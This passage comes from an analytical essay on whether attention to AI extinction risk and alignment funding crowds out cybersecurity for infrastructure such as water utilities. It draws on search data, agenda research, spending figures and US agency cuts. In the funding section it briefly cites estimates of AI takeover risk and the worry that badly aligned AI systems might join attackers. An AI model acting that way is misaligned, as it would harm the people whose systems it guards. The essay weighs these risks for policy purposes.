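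To get around this, he fitted a statistical model to searches since January 2022. The model allowed for general interest in AI driving both interest in existential risk and interest in each other topic. He then estimated the separate effect of interest in existential risk on each topic. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish that effect from zero, but there were four exceptions. Interest in existential risk seemed to raise interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, and to lower interest in copyright and, slightly, in AI ethics.

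Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, one of the strongest increases in his data, yet the model estimates that they would have risen further without the attention to existential risk. If the model is right, a topic can be crowded out even while searches for it rise. But the model may well be wrong, as he admitted, because it assumes that no unmeasured event affected two kinds of search at once. A single lawsuit against an AI company could break that assumption. People also search for "copyright" for reasons unrelated to AI.

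None of his indicators concerned infrastructure, and his study does not show whether a water-security campaigner lost followers that spring. Repeating the study with searches for ransomware or water-system hacking would be fairly easy, but the same difficulty would be worse, since one big intrusion can sharply increase such searches for a month.

### Frightening things in pairs

Another writer on AI, who takes extinction very seriously, thinks that claims of distraction should be presumed false unless somebody has evidence for them. He argues that a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make the old reasons less frightening, and more often makes them more frightening. He read the Zurich experiments as confirming this, and said that news of existential risk seemed clearly to increase concern about present harms. That overstates the results, because only the February experiment showed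 a clear increase and the later ones didn't confirm it.

He allows for exceptions. Political attention is sometimes scarce. Critics who hear five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Funders with a fixed budget have to choose between concerns, and some quick fixes for today's systems would not work on much more capable ones, so work on those fixes competes with work on preventing extinction. He also thinks that fears about AI can clash badly when their remedies conflict. Someone whose main fear is that the wrong country will build powerful AI first may want to speed up development, which alarms someone whose main fear is losing control of it.

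His presumption is reasonable for two dangers of the same technology, but much less so when one of the dangers involves a controller that has no AI in it. A story about AI hackers might well make a reader worry about the local waterworks, because it concerns both AI and cybersecurity. A story about a model that deceives its developers would be much less likely to raise that worry.

One reader also objected that the Zurich result might hold only for people who encounter both topics casually. People deeply committed to one side often dismiss the other, and committed people write the policy papers. Narayanan similarly distinguished the opinions of individuals from the coalitions that lobby governments. He doesn't think distraction has happened among coalitions either, because he has seen AI safety and AI ethics groups benefit from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, despite their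 reluctance to cooperate. That is one informed observer's judgment, and his account includes no one who represents the people who secure industrial equipment.

### The front page

Researchers on news and public opinion have studied for decades how issues compete for attention, though they looked at ordinary political issues rather than AI. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that the public agenda is zero-sum, meaning that one issue can rise only if another falls. He thought the main limit was how many issues people can keep in mind. Even when surveys let respondents list as many important issues as they like, they name four or five at most on average.

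He put the idea into an equation. For two issues, it comes to roughly this:

$$\Delta P = b\,(M \times Q) - c\,(N \times P)$$

*P* is the share of people who call an issue the country's most important problem, and *Q* is the share who name a rival issue. *M* is the previous week's coverage of the issue, and *N* is coverage of the rival. Coverage of the issue draws people away from the rival (*M × Q*), while coverage of the rival draws people away from the issue (*N × P*). The numbers *b* and *c* measure the strength of each effect.

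Zhu tested this on three issues, the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 16 polls and 48 weeks of American news from the front page of the New York Times and three networks' evening broadcasts, from June 1990 to April 1991. As he expected, coverage of the war drew public concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American troops massed, while coverage of the deficit drew it back around the government shutdown in October. But concern about the recession rose when the news covered the other two issues, perhaps because reporters kept speculating about what a war or a deficit would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four were too weak to distinguish from chance.

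He did not apply his equation to infrastructure, but it implies that a rival issue can only draw away people who already care about infrastructure security. If one person in a thousand names water security as the country's most important problem, *P* is nearly zero, and AI coverage can't reduce it much further. Like the recession, infrastructure security might even gain from its rival, whenever a reporter covering AI asks what AI could do to the power grid.

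Competition does seem to be the usual pattern over longer periods. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's polls on the "most important problem" from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, with no change in the balance over six decades. Issues tied to material values, such as prosperity and physical safety, were more likely to compete, and a safe water supply is presumably one of them. However, asking for *the* most important problem creates some of this competition, because respondents who name a new problem have to drop their old one.

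Closely related subjects can compete for news coverage or increase each other's coverage. After a ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, the press and the public mainly blamed the government and the ferry's owner. Jang, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed four months of news, blogs and tweets and found that attention to one target displaced attention to the other, whatever the outlet's politics. By contrast, when the main news programme on Swedish public television covered one environmental issue heavily between 1961 and 2010, it also covered other environmental issues more. Wars and economic crises did displace environmental coverage, but such effects may not last. In the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, the war in Ukraine overshadowed environmental news at first but not later.

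These cases fit a rough pattern. Two explanations of one event compete for space in the same article, and a war can push other news off the front page. Topics that share an editor, a reporter and interested readers may gain coverage together. It isn't obvious which of these cases is closest to that of extinction risk from AI and the security of water systems. The two seldom compete for space in the same article, and in most newsrooms the technology desk probably covers both.

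There seems to be no published series that compares coverage of AI risk with coverage of infrastructure security in 2025 or 2026, though such a count would be stronger evidence than an analogy. Researchers have counted coverage of AI and compared AI's risks with one another. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines which AI harms the world's news media prioritize, and cites several earlier studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) looks at how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and political leanings. The increase in AI coverage may have displaced other stories, but those stories need not have been about infrastructure security. A good test would copy the study of disasters during the Olympics. It would identify days when a big AI announcement filled the news for reasons unrelated to utilities, and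 check whether intrusions at water plants got less coverage on those days than similar intrusions at quieter times.

It's also possible that the risk of extinction from AI never held the public's attention long enough to displace much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They work for communications and policy groups and were arguing for a different style of campaigning, so they had some reason to stress the failure of the old one, and their judgment dates from November 2025. If they are right, concern about alignment is unlikely to have diverted much public attention from cybersecurity, and a critic would do better to look for diversion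 among officials.

### Legislators

Politicians have the same limits on their attention as everybody else and face many more demands. Zhu cites the political scientist Robert Eyestone, who observed that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time. Zhu adds that a legislature's real agenda is its budget, where choices are unavoidable. But new issues don't compete on equal terms with everything else. In *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas*, Jennings, Bevan and colleagues link the variety of subjects a government takes up to its core functions, such as defence and international affairs. If those duties come first, AI and water security may both have to compete for the remaining time. Alternatively, a government may treat both as national security issues, in which case neither is likely to be short of time.

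According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords judged that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, and it listed cyber attacks among the near-term security risks. It considered catastrophe less likely but impossible to rule out. This is an example of politicians hearing the apocalyptic case and keeping cyber attacks on their list, at least as much as it is official support for people who warn of distraction.

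### "The thing called the grid does not exist"

Specialists in grid security made a complaint much like Martin's about the "Cyber Pearl Harbor". In Axios' *Why "crashing the grid" doesn't keep cyber experts awake at night* (2018), people who protected the electricity supply said that the feared scenario, in which hackers black out the entire United States, was unrealistic and drew attention away from smaller, more likely attacks.

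Their reasoning was partly about engineering. "The thing called the grid does not exist," said an official at the Department of Homeland Security. North America has five interconnected grids, run by thousands of companies, with backup equipment at every level. Lesley Carhart of Dragos said that blacking out New York alone would take an almost prohibitive effort and would alert everyone else. By contrast, a modest local attack that cut power to an industrial plant could cost the plant as much as $50,000 a minute.

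They also described a mechanism other than limited attention. If people expect a cyberattack to look like the end of civilisation, an attack that stops one refinery seems hardly worth preparing for. Mark Orlando, of the defence company Raytheon, worried about "desensitizing people". This contrast effect could occur even in somebody with unlimited time. It would also explain the odd result from the Zurich experiments in May 2024, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of AI's present harms lower, since a biased hiring program may seem minor compared with extinction. But the contrast effect should then have appeared in June as well, and it didn't.

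Like Martin, the specialists gave no figures for work left undone. But if they were right, a utility manager in 2018 could have focused on the possibility of a nationwide blackout and neglected password security without thinking about AI at all.

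## Money for alignment and money for security

Attention is hard to measure, but funders and market researchers publish figures for spending. According to those figures, the world spends far more on cybersecurity than on alignment, so alignment could have taken at most a small share of cybersecurity's money. The share could still be large for something as small as a town's water utility.

### An argument about the next dollar

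Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubted that AI systems would wrest control from humanity. They expected AI to be most useful for short, checkable tasks, like those in engineering. It would have less of an advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is too chaotic for even a very clever planner to predict. People with good AI tools could then compete with AI systems, and prevention would deserve more work than safety researchers give it. For example, programmers might use AI to write far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would keep out both today's criminals and any future AI.

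In the comments, Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, said he generally preferred prevention research to alignment research, though he supported both. He thought malicious people using AI were the more likely danger, and prevention works against them too.

The reply almost certainly came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The commenter mentions four years of experimental work at OpenAI, and another participant credits him with Christiano's story about alignment failure. He agreed that malicious use was more likely and that defenders could plausibly win in cybersecurity. But he doubted that prevention would be enough, since people would need AI systems to guard their computers, and badly aligned ones might join the attackers.

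He also argued that cybersecurity was already getting 100 to 1,000 times as much investment as alignment. Yet he guessed that the expected harm to society, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, was about ten times greater for alignment failures than for cybersecurity failures. He thought other reasonable estimates of that ratio should fall within a factor of 10 to 100 of his. He would have been sympathetic to moving money back to cybersecurity if alignment had been much better funded.

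He didn't multiply these numbers out, but it is easy to do with one assumption, that each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of its harm. (In mathematical terms, value rises with the logarithm of spending.) Suppose alignment gets $1 million and cybersecurity gets $100 million. Doubling the first costs $1 million and doubling the second costs $100 million, so a dollar goes 100 times as far in alignment, even before anyone asks which problem is worse. In general, the value of the next dollar is proportional to harm divided by spending:

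$$\frac{\text{value of the next alignment dollar}}{\text{value of the next security dollar}} = \frac{H_A/A}{H_S/S} = \frac{H_A}{H_S} \times \frac{S}{A}$$

*H* is the expected harm from each kind of failure, and *A* and *S* are spending on alignment and security. By Christiano's guesses, the expected harm from alignment failures is 10 times that from cybersecurity failures, and security spending is 100 to 1,000 times alignment spending, so the next alignment dollar is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the next security dollar. If his harm ratio is 100 times too high, cybersecurity failures do ten times as much expected harm as alignment failures, but the next alignment dollar is still worth 10 to 100 times as much.

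Alignment's large advantage assumes that the two problems are equally tractable. Changing a default password certainly helps, but nobody knows how much doubling alignment research would improve safety. If doubling security spending removes 100 times as large a share of its problem as doubling alignment spending does, the advantage shrinks by another factor of 100. Combined with the error about harm, this would make a dollar spent on alignment worth between 10% and 100% as much as a dollar spent on security.

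The harm ratio is also very hard to check. The Center for AI Safety estimates that cybersecurity and cyberattacks cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A tenfold ratio would put the harm from alignment failures at several trillion dollars a year, nearly all of it from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Christiano put the risk of AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and someone who put it at one in a million would get a much smaller ratio.

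Christiano's comparison is also hard to apply to a pumping station, because it treats cybersecurity as a whole, including the large sums that banks and software companies spend on themselves. Suppose that small water utilities suffer 1% of the harm from weak security but get only 0.01% of the money. By the same formula, a security dollar spent there is worth 100 times the average security dollar, which cancels much of alignment's advantage. These percentages are invented, but the neglect that critics complain about would make security spending on small water utilities more valuable than the average.

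A ranking of good causes doesn't show whether one takes money from another. A donor who followed Christiano's figures could put every new dollar into alignment without taking any money from a water utility.

### The most that alignment could have taken

The lopsided spending that makes alignment look like a bargain also limits the damage it can do to security budgets. With a displacement rate of *d*, an alignment budget of *A* removes *d × A* from security. As a share of the security budget *S*, the largest possible loss is

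$$d \times \frac{A}{S}$$

If every alignment dollar would otherwise have gone to security (*d* = 1), Christiano's spending ratios give a loss of between 0.1% and 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on his guess about harm, so people who think AI takeover is a fantasy can use it too.

(Strictly, *S* should be what security would have received without any alignment spending. When *A* is this small, the actual budget is close enough.)

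The loss could still exceed that ceiling, because *d* can be greater than 1. If a $1 million campaign about rogue AI persuaded a government to cancel a $10 million grant for water security, *d* would be 10. The ceiling therefore holds only if each dollar spent on AI concerns displaces no more than one dollar of security funding.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

The alignment field has grown a lot since 2022. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the field's main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives through another.

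More than half of the expected total for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The charity reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

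"AI safety" in these figures covers more than alignment. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research, but also $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI is progressing. The Alignment Project, a fund strictly for alignment, is much smaller, with £27 million. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set it up in 2025.

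However, all these figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. The companies don't seem to publish this amount, and it could be large. If it equalled the grant total, *A* would double, and so would every percentage calculated from it.

The figures for security spending come mostly from firms that sell market research. Gartner (2025) estimated that organisations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025 and $240 billion in 2026, counting software, services and network equipment. The estimate probably excludes the wages of in-house staff who do security work such as changing passwords. Gartner has since raised its 2026 forecast to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog, but the change is too small to matter here.

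Very little of this protects operational technology (OT), and estimates of how much vary about fourfold. Frost & Sullivan's *Aerospace, Defence and Security OT Cybersecurity Solutions Market, Global, 2024–2030* gives the lowest, $4.37 billion for 2024, growing by 11.7% a year. It counts only products designed for industrial control systems and leaves out general cloud security tools. ABI Research's *OT Cybersecurity Market to Hit US$21.6 Billion by 2028* gives $12.75 billion for 2023. Its forecast for 2028 is about 69% higher, though Drives & Controls' *Surging OT cybersecurity sales could outstrip IT* describes the growth as "more than double". Global Market Insights' *Industrial Cybersecurity Market Size* (2025) gives the highest estimate, $21.7 billion for 2025.

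Part of the disagreement is probably over whether to count services. MarketPublishers' *Global Operational Technology Security Market Research Report 2026* cites a definition that Gartner has widened to include consulting and managed security. A utility's payment to a contractor for separating its networks would count under that definition, but might not under one limited to products.

In the table, *A* comes from Manifund's totals and *d* is 1. The ABI Research and Frost & Sullivan amounts are based on an assumption of steady growth between or from the years for which those firms give figures.

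| Estimate | What *S* covers | *S* in 2025 | Largest share lost | *S* in 2026 | Largest share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All information security | $213bn | 0.3% | $240bn | 0.8% |
| Global Market Insights | Industrial cybersecurity | $21.7bn | 2.6% | $23.3bn | 8% |
| ABI Research | OT cybersecurity | $15.7bn | 3.6% | $17.5bn | 11% |
| Frost & Sullivan | Products made for industrial control systems | $4.9bn | 12% | $5.5bn | 34% |

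Even if all the growth in AI safety grants had come out of security budgets, cybersecurity as a whole would still have lost less than 1% of its spending. Gartner expected security spending to grow by about $26.7 billion from 2025 to 2026, while AI safety grants were due to grow by about $1.3 billion. Without that loss, security spending would have grown by only slightly more, about $28 billion.

The 34% in the last row would be the loss to OT security only if all AI safety money would otherwise have been spent on security products for factories and power plants, which is implausible. If 1% of that money would have gone there, the loss is about 0.3%.

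AI safety funding more than tripled in a year, which raised all these percentages and weakened Christiano's case for the next alignment dollar. Total security spending was about 380 times AI safety grants in 2025 and is about 130 times in 2026. If his harm ratio of 10 is right, an alignment dollar's advantage over a security dollar has dropped from a factor of about 3,800 to about 1,300.

It may drop further. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put "tens of billions of dollars" into AI safety and governance over the next several years. At $10 billion a year, AI safety spending would be about 4% of Gartner's 2026 total and more than Frost & Sullivan's entire market. The post says a shortage of people who can find and vet projects is holding most of this money back.

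### A very small budget

The ceiling isn't useful when *S* covers only small water utilities. Westlands Advisory's *Industrial Cybersecurity Industry Analysis 2023* has a separate market forecast for water utilities, but there seems to be no public figure for how much small water utilities spend on security.

Suppose there are 50,000 of these utilities and each spends $5,000 a year, for a total of $250 million. AI safety grants in 2026 are more than seven times that. With *d* = 1, the formula gives a loss of 740%, which is impossible, since a utility can't lose more than its whole budget. The result shows only that AI safety grants are large enough to have taken the entire $250 million.

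The calculation is more informative in reverse. For these utilities to lose 10% of their security budgets, AI safety would have to divert $25 million from them. That is about 1.4 cents from each grant dollar, or *d* ≈ 0.014. If each utility spent only $500 on security, a tenth of that rate would be enough.

Almost all of the world's cybersecurity spending goes to things other than securing water pumps, so the size of that spending doesn't answer a complaint about the pumps. A better defence of alignment is that there may have been no way to redirect even 1% of its funding to them.

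### Who pays

Most grants for AI safety come from a few very rich people. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it also directed over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

AI companies pay for their own alignment teams and for some outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, for instance, announces about £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, which British and Canadian public bodies also fund.

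A town's water utility gets most of its money from customers' bills. Private owners pay for security at many power and fuel companies, usually out of what they charge customers, and governments add grants. None of these payers would have more to spend on basic security if Moskovitz stopped funding alignment, so *d* should be close to zero for them.

The funders of alignment and of infrastructure security overlap in government, where one agency may have to fund both. The two fields may also compete for staff. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to budget for "higher salaries to compete for top talent", and a utility can't match an AI laboratory's pay. However, Coefficient Giving looks for founders especially among people who already work at leading AI companies, and few of them would otherwise be working in security at a utility.

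Protecting a company's own AI systems is more likely to compete for its security budget. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on this will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% from 2026. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, more than all the AI safety grants in Manifund's digest. This isn't alignment spending, but the same manager may approve both it and a firewall for the control network.

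Software Strategies Blog puts a much larger category, "AI-amplified security", at $48.5 billion of Gartner's 2026 total and describes it as AI-enabled products. Many of these presumably do the same job as the products they replace, so counting the whole amount as money that AI has taken from ordinary security would be a mistake.

*How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant's account of trying to sell advice on AI risk, describes a similar pattern inside organisations. Most organisations weren't interested in highly capable AI or long-term safety, but they would pay for help with privacy, compliance and reputational damage. Their IT and cybersecurity teams had "suddenly found themselves responsible" for AI that they didn't fully understand. This is only one person's experience, but if it is typical, AI is taking up some security workers' time for reasons that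 have little to do with alignment.

### What donors would do instead

Alignment research could still draw money away from infrastructure security if its donors would otherwise have funded that work. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Scott Alexander expected them to move to other existential risks. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-run survival, would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and joked that Elon Musk would build "a giant tunnel through the moon".

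His argument seems even stronger for pump passwords than for AI's present harms, because passwords have less in common with what these donors care about.

Their other grants mostly fit his prediction. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that, of the about $34 million in grants that SFF recommended in 2025, 86% was for AI and 7% for biosecurity. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy also has a fund for nuclear weapons policy, and Macroscopic, a Swiss charity, also gives to animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's AI safety team also makes its biosecurity grants. Biosecurity is alignment's closest rival for the money, yet these grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

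But Alexander's argument is weaker for funders that support both AI safety and cybersecurity, because a grant for alignment might well replace a grant for security. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on AI resilience that covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and young people. The GTR AI Safety Fund, to which a German investor has committed €50 million over three to seven years, supports work on cybersecurity and on loss of control over AI. Halcyon Futures helps start new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

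Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give about $250 million for AI resilience in 2026. The foundation hasn't published how it will divide the money, but if each of the four subjects gets a quarter, model safety will get about $62 million. If the foundation instead split that money equally among the other three subjects, cybersecurity would gain about $21 million. The rate of displacement within this one foundation, *d*, would therefore be about one third, which is substantial.

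Much less of that money would go to protecting infrastructure such as pumping stations. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* divides AI-related security work into protecting AI and computing power from people, protecting computers from rogue AI, and responding to AI's hacking capabilities. A donor worried about AI might spend the whole $21 million on preventing the theft of a model. If a tenth went to small water utilities instead, they would get about $2 million, or 0.8% of the hypothetical $250 million budget.

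A charity's current grants to both alignment and biosecurity may show what it likes, but not what it would do with money it withdrew from alignment. A donor that actually withdrew would be better evidence. One candidate is the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Manifund reports that the fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that the plan seems not to have materialised. Anyone who wants to test Alexander's prediction could check the foundation's later grants for cybersecurity projects, including any for a water utility.

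## Government agencies, laws and security staff

Donors who pay for alignment rarely pay for water security, but a government may assign both subjects to the same officials. American infrastructure security has had several setbacks since 2023. The stated causes are mostly a lawsuit, complaints about censorship and a dispute over immigration.

### A requirement that never reached the pump

American states inspect each drinking-water utility every three years in a sanitary survey. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the states in a memo that existing regulations also required them to check the cybersecurity of each utility's operational technology (OT) during these surveys. This looked easy to do, since inspectors were already visiting and EPA didn't need a new law from Congress.

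The memo could lead to a default password being changed at a pumping station only if EPA had the legal authority to issue the memo, the state had inspectors who could recognise a badly secured controller, and the utility had someone to fix the controller.

The plan failed after a challenge to EPA's legal authority. On 17 April the attorneys general of Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri asked a federal appeals court to review the memo, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. They argued that EPA had made a new rule without notifying the public. Two associations of water utilities joined the case. The court suspended the memo on 12 July, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Radhika Fox, who ran EPA's water office, gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023). She still called good cybersecurity "essential" and encouraged states to review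 it voluntarily.

Water associations also had practical objections. In January 2023 they had asked EPA to drop the approach, which they considered ineffective and a burden on utilities and states, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). The American Water Works Association, one of the litigants, maintained that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job" but repeated its call for strong security measures (AWWA, 2023).

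Alarm about AI probably didn't cause water systems to lose their new security requirement. The associations were already objecting in January, and Fox's explanation doesn't mention AI. The dates could still mislead, because GPT-4 came out eleven days after EPA's memo and the public statement on AI extinction appeared six weeks before the court suspended the memo.

Concern about AI could have had more effect after EPA withdrew the requirement, when EPA could have started again with a formal rule or Congress could have given it clearer authority. Instead, EPA's *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* still listed the requirement as withdrawn in March 2026. A critic would have to show that somebody set aside work on a replacement to work on AI. Fear of losing another lawsuit seems a simpler explanation for the lack of a replacement.

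If the requirement had survived, the next shortage would probably have been at the utilities. The blogger Hammer counts about 50,000 community water systems, so states would survey nearly 17,000 a year. If each security check took four hours, the states together would need about 32 extra full-time inspectors, not counting training and travel. If each system also needed 40 hours of repairs every three years, that would require another 320 full-time workers. Both durations are guesses, but repairs surely take longer than inspections, and the utilities responsible for them are already short of technical staff.

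The EPA still inspects some water systems under other federal law. In May 2024 it reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements, according to Hammer. Some had never changed their default passwords, and others had left former employees' accounts active. Inspectors can find these problems even if they can't supply the labour to fix them.

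### A third of the staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides utilities with warnings, training and advisers. Its staff fell by about a third, from 3,395 at the end of September 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The table uses US fiscal years, which start in October. Its figure for the positions requested for 2026 comes from Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), and its other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

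| Fiscal year | White House funding request | Funding enacted | Funded positions | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $2.87bn | 3,732 | 3,178 (September) |
| 2026 | $2.38bn | $2.61bn | 2,649 requested | 2,285 (March) |
| 2027 | $2.49bn | Undecided | 2,865 requested | – |

Congress gave CISA $227 million more for 2026 than the White House had requested, but about 9% less than the year before. CISA's staff fell by 28% in six months, so the decline wasn't due only to the smaller budget.

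The timing of the departures is somewhat unclear. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), five House Democrats cite media reports that nearly 1,000 people had left or stopped active service by mid-2025. The official count barely fell until after September 2025, probably because it still included people on paid leave. The government also changed its system for publishing staff numbers in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some observers worry about inconsistencies between the old and new data.

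The White House has been open about its reasons for shrinking CISA. In the budget chapter for 2027, the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, it accused CISA of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". It was objecting to CISA's work on misinformation, and it also complained of waste and duplication. The chapter proposes a $707 million cut and doesn't mention AI. (Other reports put the cut at about $385 million, which AFCEA, an association for defence communications, describes as the net figure after internal adjustments and transfers.)

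CISA is more likely to have lost staff to immigration enforcement than to AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, citing Axios, reports that some CISA staff moved to immigration enforcement. CISA lost 1,110 employees between September 2024 and March 2026, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, gained about 9,500. Most of that growth didn't have to take resources from CISA, because a 2025 law gave the immigration agency $75 billion of its own. But a dispute in Congress over immigration enforcement shut down the whole department from 14 February to 30 April 2026. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the department had lost about 8% of its workforce during the shutdowns.

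About 111 people would have had to leave CISA for jobs in alignment to account for even a tenth of its staff losses. Some of those who left may have joined AI companies, but many took buyouts and would have left whatever they did next.

The cuts proposed for 2027 would affect infrastructure operators more directly. CISA would have fewer security advisers around the country and offer operators much less training, according to Cybersecurity Dive. MeriTalk reports that CISA would also eliminate 120 of the 145 positions in the division that works with outside organisations, a cut the agency attributed to "shifting mission priorities". It isn't clear how much harm the existing losses have done. The five Democrats wrote that "little is known" about the effects and asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to investigate.

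CISA has also had no confirmed director since January 2025. On 19 November 2026, senators questioned Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee, for less than an hour, and a partisan dispute took up a good part of that time. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* describes repeated argument over whether the riot of 6 January 2021 was an attack on the Capitol, and little discussion of his plans for the agency.

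Senator Elissa Slotkin cited AI as a reason to spend more on CISA, arguing that attackers were using it to find weaknesses faster, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. She also defended the programmes that warn utilities, saying that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the people responsible. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made a similar case that month in a report called *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The coalition asked for more money for poorly funded operators, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Both arguments were about AI-assisted hacking, so they provide little evidence about the effect of concern about alignment.

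The White House has since partly reversed course. On 25 November it announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more, and was exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Six days earlier, senators had heard that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025. If that count already included the 200 new hires, another 400 would leave CISA almost 600 below its January 2025 level.

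Two federal laws that help defenders learn about attacks also had setbacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it in November with a short extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, had resisted a longer renewal because he wanted safeguards against government censorship. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules for infrastructure operators to report serious attacks within 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules, saying it needed time to simplify them and reduce overlap with other agencies' rules. AI policy wasn't the stated cause of the lapse or the missed deadline.

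### Laws for AI companies

Some US states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires safety frameworks, requires incident reports within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers, according to Hammer. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to frontier developers. These laws are more closely related to alignment than most AI policy because they aim partly to prevent catastrophes from powerful models, including a loss of control.

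State legislators passed the AI safety laws, whereas CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, depends on Congress. A hearing in Albany or Sacramento therefore can't use up a US Senate committee's time. Competition between AI safety and cybersecurity is more plausible within a state, because states also inspect water utilities, but it depends on whether the same staff have to do both.

| Measure | Whom it regulates | Who does the government's work |
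|---|---|---|
| EPA's 2023 memo (withdrawn) | Water utilities, through state surveys | State drinking-water inspectors |
| 2022 incident-reporting law | Infrastructure operators | CISA |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Department of Financial Services |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | The largest AI systems | Department of Homeland Security |

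In New York, the financial regulator oversees AI developers, while the health department supervises drinking water. In California, the emergency office that receives reports of AI incidents also hosts the state's cybersecurity centre, so a surge of AI reports could occupy people who would otherwise help a utility after an attack. Showing diversion there would require evidence that analysts had moved to AI work or that utilities had waited longer for help.

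The federal bill that Hammer describes, the AI Kill Switch Act, could more plausibly divert attention from basic cybersecurity. A California Democrat and a Texas Republican introduced it in July 2026. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power by companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and a court would then review the order. CISA is part of the department, so its staff might have to prepare for such shutdowns. But the bill hasn't passed, and CISA's staff began leaving more than a year before it was introduced.

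Its two sponsors aren't among the five Democrats who asked for the investigation into CISA's losses, and none of those five represents California or Texas. This sample is tiny, and the same committees may still have to consider both subjects. AI companies probably bear most of the direct cost of SB 53, because they have to write the frameworks and incident reports.

### Britain changes a name

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. He also announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

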